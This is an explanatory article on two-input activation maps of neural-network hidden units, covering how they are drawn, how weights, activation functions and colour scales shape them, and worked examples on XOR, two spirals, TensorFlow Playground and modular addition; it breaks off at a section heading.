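# Two-input activation maps: plotting what makes a hidden unit respond

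## What a two-input activation map is and how it is drawn

A two-input activation map shows how strongly one unit inside a neural network responds as two of the network's inputs vary. The two inputs are the axes, and the colour at each point gives the unit's activation. People draw these maps to find out what a unit has learned to detect. Teaching demonstrations such as TensorFlow Playground draw them for very small networks, and researchers draw them for units in language models that add two numbers.

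A map of a network with exactly two inputs omits only what lies beyond its edges and between its grid points. If the network has more inputs, whoever draws the map has to decide what to do with the others, and much of the difficulty in reading these maps comes from that decision.

### Networks, units and activations

A neural network is a function that turns some numbers (its inputs) into other numbers (its outputs) through a long series of small calculations. The numbers it computes on the way are its hidden units, also called neurons. A hidden unit that receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, does its work in two steps:

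z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

h = f(z)

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each input counts and in which direction. The bias b shifts the total up or down whatever the inputs are. Equivalently, *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture* (Fahlman and Lebiere, 1990) treats the bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals +1. The sum z is the unit's pre-activation, f is the activation function, and its result h is the unit's activation. Training adjusts all the weights and biases until the network's outputs match a set of examples.

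Nearly everything that follows uses one of three activation functions. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 when z is 0. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) has the same S shape but ranges from −1 to +1 and equals 0 when z is 0. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

Rose-Hulman's *Two-Neuron XOR Network* has a hidden unit with both weights equal to 1 and a bias of −0.5, so h = σ(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5). This formula gives 0.38 when both inputs are 0, 0.62 when one of them is 1, and 0.82 when both are 1. The page's table rounds these values to 0, 1 and 1, which makes the unit look like a clean "either input is on" detector. A map shows the unrounded values, so readers can see that the unit is a rather soft detector.

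A first-layer unit is a hidden unit that receives only the network's inputs. Units in later layers receive the activations of other units. Their activations still depend on the network's inputs, so they have maps too, but a single weighted sum of those inputs can't describe these maps.

### The definition and the procedure

For a network with two inputs, the map of a unit is the graph of its activation h(x₁, x₂). For a network with n inputs, x₁ and x₂ go on the axes and the other inputs stay fixed at the held values c₃, …, cₙ, so the map is the graph of h(x₁, x₂, c₃, …, cₙ).

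Gunay (2000), in *Representing the Input Space at the Hidden Units*, a page from a software manual, briefly describes the method as changing the input variables along their ranges and plotting the activation of the hidden unit. The steps in more detail are as follows.

1. Choose a hidden unit, two inputs, and a range for each of the two.
2. Lay a grid of evenly spaced points over the rectangle that the ranges define.
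3. Fix any other inputs at their held values.
4. Run the network once at each grid point and record the unit's activation.
5. Colour each grid cell by the recorded number, and add a legend that ties colours to numbers.

The trained weights stay fixed throughout. The calculation uses nothing downstream of the unit, and Gunay deliberately leaves out the output layer because what that layer does with a unit is separate from what the unit responds to. The same five steps also work for an output. In *Interactive multi-layer perceptron*, a web demonstration, the reader changes the weights and biases of a network with two hidden units and watches the heat map of its output change.

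Drawing a map on a grid of 20 by 20 points takes 400 runs of the network, which a small network can finish in a fraction of a second. Covering every input this way soon becomes impractical as inputs are added, because ten inputs at 20 levels each would need 20¹⁰ runs, or about ten trillion. *Exploring Neural Networks Visually in the Browser*, an article built around a small network simulator, gives this as the reason the simulator accepts only networks with two inputs and one output. One surface can then show the whole input range.

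The activation can also be shown as height. Gunay plots it as a surface above the plane and colours the surface as well, which makes slopes easier to judge, but a ridge can hide whatever lies behind it. With three inputs, no dimension is left for height, so the manual uses coloured slices through a cube instead.

Three variants of the map are common for networks with more than two inputs. A slice is drawn with the other inputs held at one set of values. An averaged map colours each point by the unit's mean activation over many settings of the other inputs. A scatter map plots real data points by their values on two inputs, without a grid, and colours each one by the unit's activation.

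### One hidden unit in an XOR network

The Python library conx, which is used to build and inspect neural networks, has a function called plot_activation_map that draws these maps. Its documentation demonstrates the function on XOR, or "exclusive or", a standard toy problem in which the correct output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The example network has two inputs, four sigmoid hidden units and one sigmoid output. The caller supplies the layer and the two units to use as axes, then the layer and number of the unit to plot.

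For one of the four hidden units, the documentation also gives the activations behind the colours, as a table of 20 rows and 20 columns. All 400 values lie between 0.04 and 0.49. The input x₁ runs from 0 at the left to 1 at the right, and x₂ runs from 1 at the top to 0 at the bottom. Many programs put the first row of a table at the top of an image, so a table that starts at x₂ = 0 comes out upside down.

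The documentation does not list this unit's weights, but we can calculate them from the corners of the table. The inverse of the sigmoid, z = ln(h/(1 − h)), converts each printed activation to a pre-activation.

| x₁ | x₂ | Activation printed by conx | Pre-activation (arithmetic from the printed value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.49 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.28 | −0.94 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.09 | −2.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.04 | −3.18 |

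At (0, 0) both weighted inputs are zero, leaving only the bias, so b is about −0.04. Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0) adds only w₁, so w₁ is about −0.94 + 0.04 = −0.90. Moving from (0, 0) to (0, 1) adds only w₂, so w₂ is about −2.31 + 0.04 = −2.27.

Three corners were used to recover these numbers, so the fourth can test them. At (1, 1), the recovered numbers predict a pre-activation of −0.04 − 0.90 − 2.27 = −3.21, and σ(−3.21) is 0.039, which rounds to the table's 0.04. An interior point also agrees. In the eleventh row and eleventh column, where x₁ is about 0.53 and x₂ about 0.47, the formula gives 0.169 and the table has 0.17.

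Rounding limits how exact the recovered numbers can be. A printed 0.09 could stand for anything from 0.085 to 0.095. With the same leeway at every corner, w₁ could be between −0.95 and −0.86, and w₂ between −2.36 and −2.19. The prediction for the fourth corner then ranges from about 0.035 to 0.043, which still agrees with the printed value. This agreement is a useful check because the prediction could have been wrong. The pre-activation of a first-layer unit is a sum of one term per input, so the effects of switching on x₁ and x₂ must add up, and three numbers account for this unit's entire map. The effects would not have to add up in a unit that received other hidden units' activations.

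A later edition of the documentation, ConX's *Plotting*, repeats the exercise on a different network, with three hidden units. The unit whose activations it prints is much steeper, with values of 0.90 at (0, 0), 0.02 at (1, 0), 0.03 at (0, 1) and 0.00 at (1, 1). The same arithmetic gives a bias of about 2.2 and two weights of about −6. The fourth corner hardly tests the formula, which predicts roughly 0.0001 there, because every value below 0.005 prints as 0.00. Activations near the ends of the sigmoid's range carry very little information about the pre-activation once they are rounded to two decimals.

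ConX also checks a map of the network's output by running single points through the network by hand. This is a good habit with any plotting code, because a map with swapped axes still looks plausible. The output is 0.07 at (0, 0) and 0.10 at (1, 1), both close to the correct answer of 0. At (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.92. XOR has no correct answer for that point, and the training set contains only the four corners. The colour in the middle of the map accurately shows this network's output there, but the task did not require that output, and another network that solves XOR equally well could produce a quite different one.

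### What each choice changes

The range of inputs plotted can change how a unit appears to behave. On the square from 0 to 1, the four-unit network's hidden unit never gets above 0.49, so it can look as if it never really switches on. On a square from −1 to 1, the same unit would show a clear divide between a high region and a low one, and the recovered weights predict a value of about 0.96 at the corner (−1, −1). Both maps would be correct, but which is more useful depends on the inputs the network receives, and for XOR those never go below 0.

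The range should therefore come from the data. The benchmark file *Two Spirals*, which Scott Fahlman maintained, asks for a network that can tell apart two sets of points on interlocking spirals. The outermost points lie 6.5 units from the centre, so a map from 0 to 1 on each axis would cover less than one per cent of the square that holds the data. Drawing far beyond the data is also a mistake, because the map there, though still accurate about the network, shows behaviour that may never occur in use.

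A coarse grid does little harm to the map of a first-layer sigmoid unit, because the unit's activation only rises or only falls along any straight line across the map. At worst, a steep edge looks blurred or slightly out of place. A coarse grid can do more harm when a unit's response repeats. *Exploring Neural Networks Visually in the Browser* shows first-layer units with an unusual activation function, z·cos(z), whose plots switch between positive and negative several times across the square.

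Suppose a unit's activation follows a cosine wave that completes 18 cycles as x₁ goes from 0 to 1. A grid with 20 columns samples it at steps of 1/19, so the wave advances 18/19 of a cycle between columns. The sampled values exactly match those of a wave that completes one cycle, and the map shows a single dark band between two bright edges instead of 18 narrow dark stripes. With 19 cycles, every column falls on a crest and the map is one flat colour, as if the activation did not depend on x₁. Software that smooths colours between grid points makes the false band look more convincing.

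A grid needs more than two points per cycle to avoid this, so 20 columns can show at most nine full cycles. Since nobody usually knows in advance how fine a unit's stripes are, a practical check is to redraw the map on a grid at least twice as fine and see whether the pattern changes.

A map's colour scale can run from the unit's lowest value to its highest, or several maps can share one scale. With separate scales, the first ConX unit reaches the brightest colour at 0.49 and the steeper unit in ConX's later example reaches it at 0.90, so side by side they look like equally strong detectors of two low inputs. On a shared scale from 0 to 1, the first unit is visibly dimmer. Separate scales also exaggerate small differences. For example, a unit that varies only between 0.500 and 0.501 gets the full range of colours and seems to respond strongly.

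In all their pictures, Fahlman and Lebiere use black for strongly negative values, white for strongly positive values, and grey for values close to zero. This suits tanh units, whose activations have fixed limits and a natural midpoint. ReLU has no upper limit, so a shared scale has to extend to the most active unit in the set, and one unit with very large values can leave the others looking almost blank. In its instructions for displaying the activations of an image-recognition network, MathWorks rescales unbounded values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This makes patterns easy to see but hides how large the activations are, unless the legend keeps the original numbers. Separate scales are better for seeing where a unit responds, while a shared scale is better for comparing how much several units respond.

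A map can show a unit's pre-activation or its activation. The pre-activation of a first-layer unit is a tilted flat plane, so its map is an even gradient from one side to the other. The activation function bends that plane. Sigmoid and tanh flatten it at both ends, and ReLU flattens everything below zero. In the table for the steeper conx unit, every entry in a large area on the right is 0.00, although the pre-activation calculated from the recovered weights keeps falling there, from about −5 to below −9.

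The difference between activation and pre-activation matters most for a ReLU unit that has stopped responding. In *Exploring Neural Networks Visually in the Browser*, a reader who trains the simulated network on around 250,000 examples and then clicks through the hidden units should eventually find one whose plot is entirely grey. This unit outputs 0 for every input in the range, and training can no longer revive it because the slope of ReLU is zero wherever its output is zero. Its activation map looks the same whether the pre-activation is just under zero or far below it. A pre-activation map shows the difference, and also shows which inputs come closest to switching the unit on. However, later units receive only the activation, so a reader of a pre-activation map may explain the network's behaviour by differences that ReLU has removed and that never affect the network's output. A caption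 should state which quantity the colours represent.

### Names in use, and plots that look similar

These pictures have no standard name. Fahlman and Lebiere call them "receptive field" diagrams, a term from neuroscience, and print them in pairs. The first picture in each pair shows the output of the network built so far, and the second shows the receptive field of the hidden unit that the training method adds next. The *Two Spirals* file uses the same term and notes that two-input problems are interesting because one can display the receptive field of any unit in the network. *Exploring Neural Networks Visually in the Browser* calls them "response plots", by analogy with the frequency response of a digital filter. Some authors use "feature heatmap" for units in language models. When the two axes are the numbers in an arithmetic prompt, the usual name is "operand plot", which a reader's review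 of Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* uses for that paper's pictures of addition.

Two of the older names, "activation map" and "receptive field", have a second meaning in image recognition. An activation map is often the grid of numbers that one filter produces as it slides across an image, also called a feature map. Packt's *Visualizing the learning process with activation-based methods* uses the term this way. The axes of that grid are positions in a single image, while the axes of a two-input map are quantities that the person drawing it varies freely. "Receptive field" commonly means the patch of the image that can influence a given unit.

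Some plots have hidden units on their axes. The conx function can also draw these. Given a hidden layer in place of the input layer, it colours the plane by the network's output as two hidden units vary. Such a plot shows how later layers use those units, but it can include combinations of values that no input produces. The first conx unit stays below 0.5 for all inputs between 0 and 1, so the upper half of an axis from 0 to 1 would show values the unit never takes for those inputs. In *Visualizations of 2-D hidden unit space*, Munro (1992) worked with networks whose single hidden layer had two units, so one plane could show the state of the whole layer.

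An activation atlas is very different from a two-input activation map, despite the similar name. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) starts from a million photographs and records the activations of all the units in a layer at one random spot in each, which gives a list of perhaps 512 numbers per photograph. A layout algorithm called UMAP arranges the lists on a plane so that similar ones lie close together. The method then divides the plane into cells, averages the lists within each cell, and generates an image that would produce roughly that average. Each cell depicts the combined activity of a layer, and the axes of the atlas do not measure any input. In a two-input activation map, each axis shows the values of one input, and the colour at a point shows the activation of one hidden unit.

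## Reading the map of a network that has only two inputs

When a network has only two inputs, there are no others to hold fixed, and reading a unit's map is mostly geometry. A first-layer unit's map has a simple structure that follows directly from its weights. Later units combine first-layer maps into bands, corners and islands, and their maps are harder to describe.

### Straight edges and parallel contours

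A contour joins points with the same activation, as a contour line on a hiking map joins points at the same altitude. A first-layer unit computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and then h = f(z), so all points with the same z have the same activation. For any k, the points where w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = k form a straight line. Changing k shifts this line without turning it, because its direction depends only on w₁ and w₂. The contours are therefore straight and parallel for any activation function.

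The contour where z = 0 is the unit's edge. A ReLU unit switches on there, a sigmoid unit has an activation of 0.5, and a tanh unit changes sign. The edge is at right angles to the arrow (w₁, w₂), and the activation rises in the direction of the arrow. If w₂ is zero, the edge is vertical and the activation does not depend on x₂. If the two weights are equal, the edge slopes down from left to right at 45 degrees. These angles look right only if both axes have the same scale.

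Larger weights make the unit steeper. Let ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂²) be the length of the arrow. Moving a distance d straight across the edge changes z by ‖w‖ × d, so doubling both weights halves the width of the transition. A sigmoid rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as z goes from −2.2 to 2.2, so its transition is about 4.4/‖w‖ wide. For the first conx unit, with recovered weights of −0.90 and −2.27, that width is 1.8, which is more than the diagonal of the unit square. For the steeper ConX unit, it is about 0.5. The bias then sets where the edge lies, at a distance of |b|/‖w‖ from the origin.

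A Dartmouth course page calls a function with this structure a ridge function, meaning it depends on the inputs only through one weighted sum. For the three activation functions used here, its map is a ramp or a step, so a ridge function need not have a crest despite its name.

### How ReLU, tanh and sigmoid look

All three functions give the same set of parallel lines if the weights are the same, but they space the colours differently. On the active side of a ReLU unit's edge, the activation rises at a constant rate all the way across the map, so contours drawn at equal steps of activation are evenly spaced. Tanh and sigmoid flatten out on both sides, so their contours crowd together around the edge.

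Tanh and sigmoid maps are hard to tell apart by eye because tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1. If each colour scale covers its function's full range, a tanh unit's map is identical to that of a sigmoid unit with weights and bias twice as large. Only the legend distinguishes them. The difference affects the next layer, because on its "off" side a sigmoid unit contributes almost nothing, while a tanh unit contributes about −1 times its outgoing weight.

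Some features of a map are arbitrary, because different weights can give the same network. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output the same for every input, but makes the unit's map ten times brighter. Readers can therefore tell little about a ReLU unit's importance from the steepness of its map unless they also know the outgoing weights. For a tanh unit, reversing the signs of all the incoming weights, the bias and the outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged, but swaps the map's light and dark sides. Readers therefore can't tell which side a tanh unit detects without looking at how the next layer uses it.

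### Bands, corners and islands

A second-layer unit multiplies each first-layer activation by a weight, adds up the results, and applies its own activation function to the total. Suppose A, B and C are steep first-layer sigmoid units, each close to 1 on one side of its edge and close to 0 on the other. A second-layer sigmoid unit can then produce the following shapes.

| Shape in the second-layer map | Arrangement of first-layer edges | Second-layer pre-activation |
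|---|---|---|
| Band | A and B are parallel, and B switches on farther along | 10A − 10B − 5 |
| Corner | A and B cross | 10A + 10B − 15 |
| Triangular island | A, B and C enclose a triangle | 10A + 10B + 10C − 25 |

In each case the pre-activation is 5 inside the shape and −5 or lower outside it. The sigmoid turns these values into 0.993 inside and at most 0.007 outside.

The shapes have soft outlines because the first-layer steps are gradual. For example, the corner with A = σ(10x₁) and B = σ(10x₂) picks out the upper-right quadrant, and its second-layer unit reaches 0.5 where A + B = 1.5. Far up the vertical side, B is almost 1, so the outline lies where A = 0.5, at x₁ = 0. On the diagonal, A and B must both be 0.75, which happens at x₁ = x₂ = 0.11. The corner is therefore rounded, and it would be more rounded if the first-layer units were less steep.

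A second-layer unit that takes input from only two first-layer units cannot make an island, whether the units are sigmoid or ReLU. Two lines cannot enclose a finite area, so the region where the unit is on extends to infinity in some direction. Any apparent island in its map must continue past the plotted range.

Combining enough of these pieces can give almost any picture. In *How Neural Nets Work*, Lapedes and Farber (1987) took a geometrical view of networks and showed that two hidden layers can accurately approximate a large class of functions. The Dartmouth page gives the stronger classical result that a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. The output map alone therefore cannot show how a network arrives at its answer, and the hidden units' maps add information that the output map lacks.

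### A ReLU network that solves XOR

No single weighted sum can solve XOR. For any function of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, the values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as the values at (1, 0) and (0, 1), but XOR requires the first total to be 0 and the second to be 2. The course exercise *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks* finds that the best linear fit has weights of zero and a bias of 0.5, so the map of that fit is a single colour.

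The textbook *Deep Learning*, by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, uses XOR to introduce ReLU networks, as Ma (2025) recounts in *Deep Learning Book 6.1*. Two hidden units are enough:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

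At the four corners, h₁ equals the number of inputs that are on, and h₂ is positive only if both are. The output is h₁, with 2 subtracted when both inputs are on, which gives XOR even though neither hidden unit detects XOR by itself.

On the unit square, the map of h₁ is a ramp that rises from the lower left to the upper right. The boundary where h₁ turns on passes through the corner (0, 0), so the half of the plane where it is off lies outside the picture, and a reader could easily mistake h₁ for a unit with no activation function. The map of h₂ is flat at zero below the diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and rises to 1 at the corner (1, 1).

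Both hidden units depend only on the sum s = x₁ + x₂, so the output does too. It is 0 when s is below 0, s when s is between 0 and 1, and 2 − s when s is above 1. On the map this is a ridge with a constant height of 1 along the line s = 1, which passes through (1, 0) and (0, 1). The ridge slopes down to 0 at the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). Beyond (1, 1) the output keeps falling, reaching −2 at (2, 2).

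The truth table fixes only four points of this map. A different network with two ReLU units, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), also gets all four exactly right. Its output is the distance between the two inputs, |x₁ − x₂|, so its map has a valley along the line x₁ = x₂, where the first network's map has slopes and a crest. At (0.5, 0.5), the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. The two maps differ across most of the square, even though both networks have zero error on the training points.

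### The polygons in a ReLU map

The ridge consists of flat, tilted pieces that meet in straight creases, and so does the map of every ReLU network. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) studied these pieces in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, where they define a linear region as a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network's function is linear. A ReLU unit outputs zero when it is off and its pre-activation when it is on. As long as no unit switches, the network computes a single weighted sum of its inputs, and the map is a tilted plane.

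With two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit's edge is a straight line across the map, and these lines cut it into polygons. A new line adds the most polygons when it crosses every earlier line at a separate point. The n-th line then passes through n polygons and splits each in two. Starting from one undivided plane, n units can therefore make at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 polygons, which is 4 for two units, 56 for ten and 211 for twenty. The XOR network makes three instead of four because its two edges are parallel.

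In later layers the edges can bend. Within one polygon, a second-layer unit's inputs are all linear, so its edge is straight. Where the edge crosses into a neighbouring polygon, a first-layer unit switches on or off, which changes the weighted sum and the direction of the edge. This can produce closed shapes with straight sides. For example, the unit ReLU(1 − |x₁| − |x₂|) needs four ReLU units below it, because |x₁| = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) and likewise for x₂. Its map is a pyramid of height 1 at the origin, and its diamond-shaped outline bends on the two axes, where the first-layer units switch.

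Montúfar and colleagues explain such shapes as folding. Taking |x₁| and |x₂| folds the plane along both axes, so that all four quadrants overlap. A unit that draws one straight edge on the folded plane produces four edges on the unfolded one, and these form the diamond. The XOR network also folds its input, since it gives the same output at s = 0.3 and s = 1.7. This fold is why (0, 0) and (1, 1) get the same answer. Further layers can fold the plane again, which repeats a pattern many times with few extra units.

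Montúfar and colleagues show that any ReLU network with N hidden units has at most 2^N linear regions, by counting the possible combinations of units that are on and off. For 20 units, that is over a million. They also found that on a classification task, a network with two layers of ten hidden units followed the desired boundary more accurately than one with a single layer of twenty. However, their counts apply to what some choice of weights could achieve, and a trained network may have far fewer regions.

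The pieces can be hard to see in an ordinary map because only the slope of the activation changes at a crease, without a jump in its value. Colouring each combination of active units differently makes the polygons easy to see. Sigmoid and tanh networks have no such pieces, although a very steep tanh unit can approximate a sharp step.

### Two spirals

Alexis Wieland of the MITRE Corporation proposed the two-spirals task, which requires much more complicated maps than XOR. His code, reproduced in the benchmark file *Two Spirals*, generates 194 points, 97 on each spiral. Each spiral makes three full turns as its radius shrinks from 6.5 to 0.5. For every point (x₁, x₂) on one spiral, the other has a point at (−x₁, −x₂). The radius shrinks by two units per turn, so neighbouring arms, which belong to opposite spirals, are one unit apart. The correct answer changes five or six times along a straight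 line outwards from the centre. That line can cross the edge of a first-layer unit with a sigmoid, tanh or ReLU activation at most once.

Lang and Witbrock (1988), in *Learning to Tell Two Spirals Apart*, described the task as easy to visualize but hard for a network to learn. Their network had three hidden layers of five units each, and "short-cut" connections gave every unit the inputs and the activations of all earlier layers. It had 138 weights, counting biases. Training with standard back-propagation, which adjusts all the weights together to reduce the error, averaged 20,000 passes through the training points over three runs.

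Short-cut connections change what a later unit's map can look like, because the unit can take a straight ramp directly from the inputs and bend it with the activations of earlier units. These connections do not make training reliable, however. A teaching notebook for conx, also called *Two Spirals*, builds a very similar network, and its author reports never getting it to learn the task. One run had an error of 0.691 when the author stopped it after 1,510 passes, almost the same as the 0.693 that a network gets by giving each spiral a probability of one half at every point. Lang and Witbrock needed far more passes than that, so the failure is better evidence about the training than about what such a network can represent.

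Fahlman and Lebiere used the task to test Cascade-Correlation, a training method that adds hidden units one at a time. The method first trains the output without any hidden units. It then creates a candidate unit that receives both inputs and the activations of all existing hidden units, and adjusts the candidate's incoming weights to maximize

S = |Σ (V − V̄)(E − Ē)|

where V is the candidate's activation for a training point, E is the network's remaining error there, and V̄ and Ē are their averages over all the training points. A large S means that the candidate's activation rises and falls along with the error, or opposite to it. The method then freezes the candidate's incoming weights for good, retrains the weights to the output, and repeats the cycle until the error is small enough.

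In Cascade-Correlation, a unit's map stays the same after the unit joins the network, whereas in ordinary training every unit's map keeps changing until the end. This makes the maps unusually easy to read as a history of how the network was built. The technical report on the method shows a network with 12 hidden units in pairs of pictures, so a reader can look for what the output still gets wrong and then see which of those errors the new unit covers.

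The first hidden unit receives only the two inputs, so its map has a single straight edge. The second also receives the first unit's activation. That activation is almost constant far from the first unit's edge, at −1 on one side and +1 on the other, so the second unit's contours there are straight and run in the same direction on both sides. The change in the constant shifts the contours, so they have to bend near the first unit's edge to join up. Each later unit can combine the bends of all the units before it.

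In the network that Fahlman and Lebiere show, these bends soon add up to spirals. They report that the first six units follow the first one and a half turns smoothly and regularly, with each new unit's map wrapping farther around the origin than the last. The later units pick up whatever chunks of error remain, although some wrapping is still visible. A short phrase such as "one more half-turn of the spiral" can therefore describe an early unit's map, while a late unit's map is a patchwork that makes sense only in light of the errors the earlier units left.

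The colours in a unit's map do not show whether the unit raises or lowers the output. S does not depend on the sign of the correlation, so a unit may be positive where the error is positive or where it is negative, and the output weight compensates. A unit can therefore lower the output in a region that is white on its map.

The finished network classifies all 194 points correctly, but its output map becomes lumpy beyond the first one and a half turns. Fahlman and Lebiere attribute this to the wider spacing of the training points there. Wieland's code supports this explanation, since it places neighbouring points on the same arm about 0.1 units apart near the centre and about 1.3 units apart at the outer end. The outer points therefore constrain the output between them much less, and a point's nearest neighbour there can belong to the other class because the opposite spiral is only one unit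 away.

The tidy early sequence comes from a single network and may be neater than most. Fahlman and Lebiere ran the task 100 times with their method. Every run succeeded, using 12 to 19 hidden units and 15.2 on average, and only four runs used as few as 12. Fahlman and Lebiere describe the maps by eye and don't measure how far each one wraps around the origin.

### TensorFlow Playground

TensorFlow Playground, a web page where visitors build and train a small network without writing code, brought such maps to a much wider audience. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes its design. The page shows the network as a diagram with a map inside each unit's box, and all the maps update as the network trains. The thickness and colour of the connecting curves show the size and sign of the weights. Pointing at a unit enlarges its map so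 that the visitor can compare it with the data.

Visitors choose the data set, the number of layers and units, the activation function and several training settings. They can also give the network features computed from the inputs, such as x₁², x₂² or x₁x₂. First-layer contours are then no longer straight, because the unit's weighted sum is linear in these features but not in x₁ and x₂. For example, a unit with equal weights on x₁² and x₂² has circular contours. A curved edge in the first column of maps is therefore a reason to check which input features are switched on.

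Google has written a set of exercises for the Playground that rely on reading these maps. Its XOR data set differs from the four-point version. The points fill all four quadrants, and the class depends on whether x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. Google's answer is that three ReLU units in one hidden layer are enough. In a successful run, one map has a nearly vertical edge, another a nearly horizontal one, and the third a diagonal one. The following sum shows why this combination works:

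ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

If both inputs are positive, the terms cancel, and if both are negative, every term is zero. If the signs differ, the sum is negative, and its size is the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂|. Adding a small positive bias then gives a positive output for matching signs and a negative output for opposite signs, except in thin strips along the axes.

Google also points out that a network with only one unit in its first layer cannot model these data well, however many layers follow. Every later unit depends only on the first unit's weighted sum, so every later map has the same parallel contours. Any contour that misses the origin crosses quadrants of both classes, so the network must give some points from opposite classes the same output. A network with one first-layer unit can still solve the four-point version of XOR, because the inputs sum to 1 at both positive points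 and to 0 or 2 at the others.

Some runs with three units do no better than a network with two, and in these runs Google tells learners to look for duplicate maps. Two ReLU units with the same edge, facing the same way, contribute only what one unit could. Adding more units makes the network more likely to end up with enough different edges. In another exercise on the same data, the output map took a different shape on each run, and the final error on test data varied almost twofold. Much larger networks can also memorize noise, which can show up in the output map as an island around a single mislabelled point.

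Smilkov and colleagues use the maps to diagnose networks in a similar way. In one example, a network has more layers and units than it needs, and several units in its first hidden layer have already learned to separate the two classes. They add that many other units in such networks often have little effect on the final result. The maps can show that a unit separates the classes, but not how much it affects the result, because that depends on what later layers do with it. The thickness of the unit's outgoing connections hints at its effect, and switching the unit off tests it properly.

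Their account of failed training is less consistent. They write that viewers will often see the weights going to zero, with no build-up of complexity from one layer to the next. But the caption of the accompanying example describes thick connections and high-contrast maps in a network trained at the highest available learning rate (the setting for how far each step changes the weights). These symptoms are opposites, because weights near zero make a unit's transition so wide that its map is almost one colour, while very large weights make it so narrow that a tanh or sigmoid map is almost entirely at its two extremes. Training then tends to stall, since both functions are nearly flat at their extremes and small changes to the weights barely alter the activation. A network that has correctly learned a sharp boundary can also produce a high-contrast map, so the reader has to check the output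 against the data before calling it a failure.

Smilkov and colleagues believe that the Playground helps beginners develop an intuition for neural networks, but their evidence is anecdotal. They report that onlookers laughed and even gasped as a network tried and failed to classify the spirals, that people on Reddit competed to find settings that worked, and that sharing configurations as links was invaluable in their own teaching. They also cite a review which found that educational animation does not always help learners, but that there is good evidence for it in simulations. None of this evidence compares Playground users with people who learned the same material another way, or tests whether users can correctly read the map of a unit they have not seen before.

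## Maps over pairs of whole numbers: modular addition

In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. Clocks work this way with p = 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Researchers often choose a prime such as 59, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs. A table with a column for each a and a row for each b can therefore show a unit's activation for every possible input. The earlier maps could show only some of the points within a limited range, because their inputs could take any value.

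XOR is the smallest case of this task, since it is addition modulo 2. With larger p, though, the network does not receive a as a quantity. Each number has either an input line of its own, which is 1 when that number is present and 0 otherwise, or an embedding, a learned list of values that stands for it. Before training, 7 is therefore no more similar to 8 than to 30. A first-layer unit has a separate weight for each value of a and each value of b, and its pre-activation is

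z(a, b) = g(a) + h(b)

where g and h are now two lists of p numbers, with the bias included in one of them. Nothing forces neighbouring entries to be close, so the straight contours of the previous maps are gone. The edges also lose their meaning. After p − 1 comes 0 again, so the left edge of the map adjoins the right edge and the top adjoins the bottom.

### Waves across and down the map

In principle g and h could be any lists, but training tends to turn them into waves. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found this in a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models. As *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) recounts, they trained it on only 30% of the pairs, and it eventually got all of the other 70% right. Such late generalisation, long after a network has memorised its training examples, is known as grokking. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in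 *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, give the usual description of a single unit, which they call a simple neuron:

z(a, b) = cos(2πfa/p + φ₁) + cos(2πfb/p + φ₂)

Here f is a frequency (the number of cycles the wave completes as a runs through all its values), no longer the activation function. The phases φ₁ and φ₂ shift the two waves sideways. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) compared this formula with the pre-activations in a transformer that adds modulo 59 and reported a near-perfect match, though they analysed only one training run in detail.

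The map of such a unit looks like an egg carton. If x and y are the two angles inside the cosines, then cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x + y)/2) cos((x − y)/2), so the pre-activation is zero along diagonal lines running in both directions. These lines cut the map into diamonds that are alternately positive and negative, and ReLU keeps the positive ones, which cover about half the map. The map has f peaks across and f down. With f = 11 and p = 59, it has 121 bright spots about five cells apart, which most people would mistake for speckle.

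A two-dimensional Fourier transform brings order to the speckle. It rewrites the table as a sum of waves, each with m cycles across the map and n cycles down it. The strength and phase of each wave come from

F(m, n) = Σ z(a, b) e^(−2πi(ma + nb)/p)

where the sum runs over all pairs. If n = 0, the wave varies only with a and gives vertical stripes. If m = 0, it varies only with b. If m = n, it varies only with a + b and gives diagonal stripes, and if n = −m, it varies only with a − b. A simple neuron has four non-zero entries, at (f, 0), (−f, 0), (0, f) and (0, −f), and the negative ones mirror the positive ones. One frequency, two phases and an overall size therefore replace 3,481 numbers. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, use this transform to find each unit's main frequency and then study all units with the same frequency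 as a group.

The transform also shows that, for any g and h, the table g(a) + h(b) contains no wave in which m and n are both nonzero. So the pre-activation of a first-layer unit has no component that depends on a + b alone, although the network has to compute a + b.

### The parallelogram constraint

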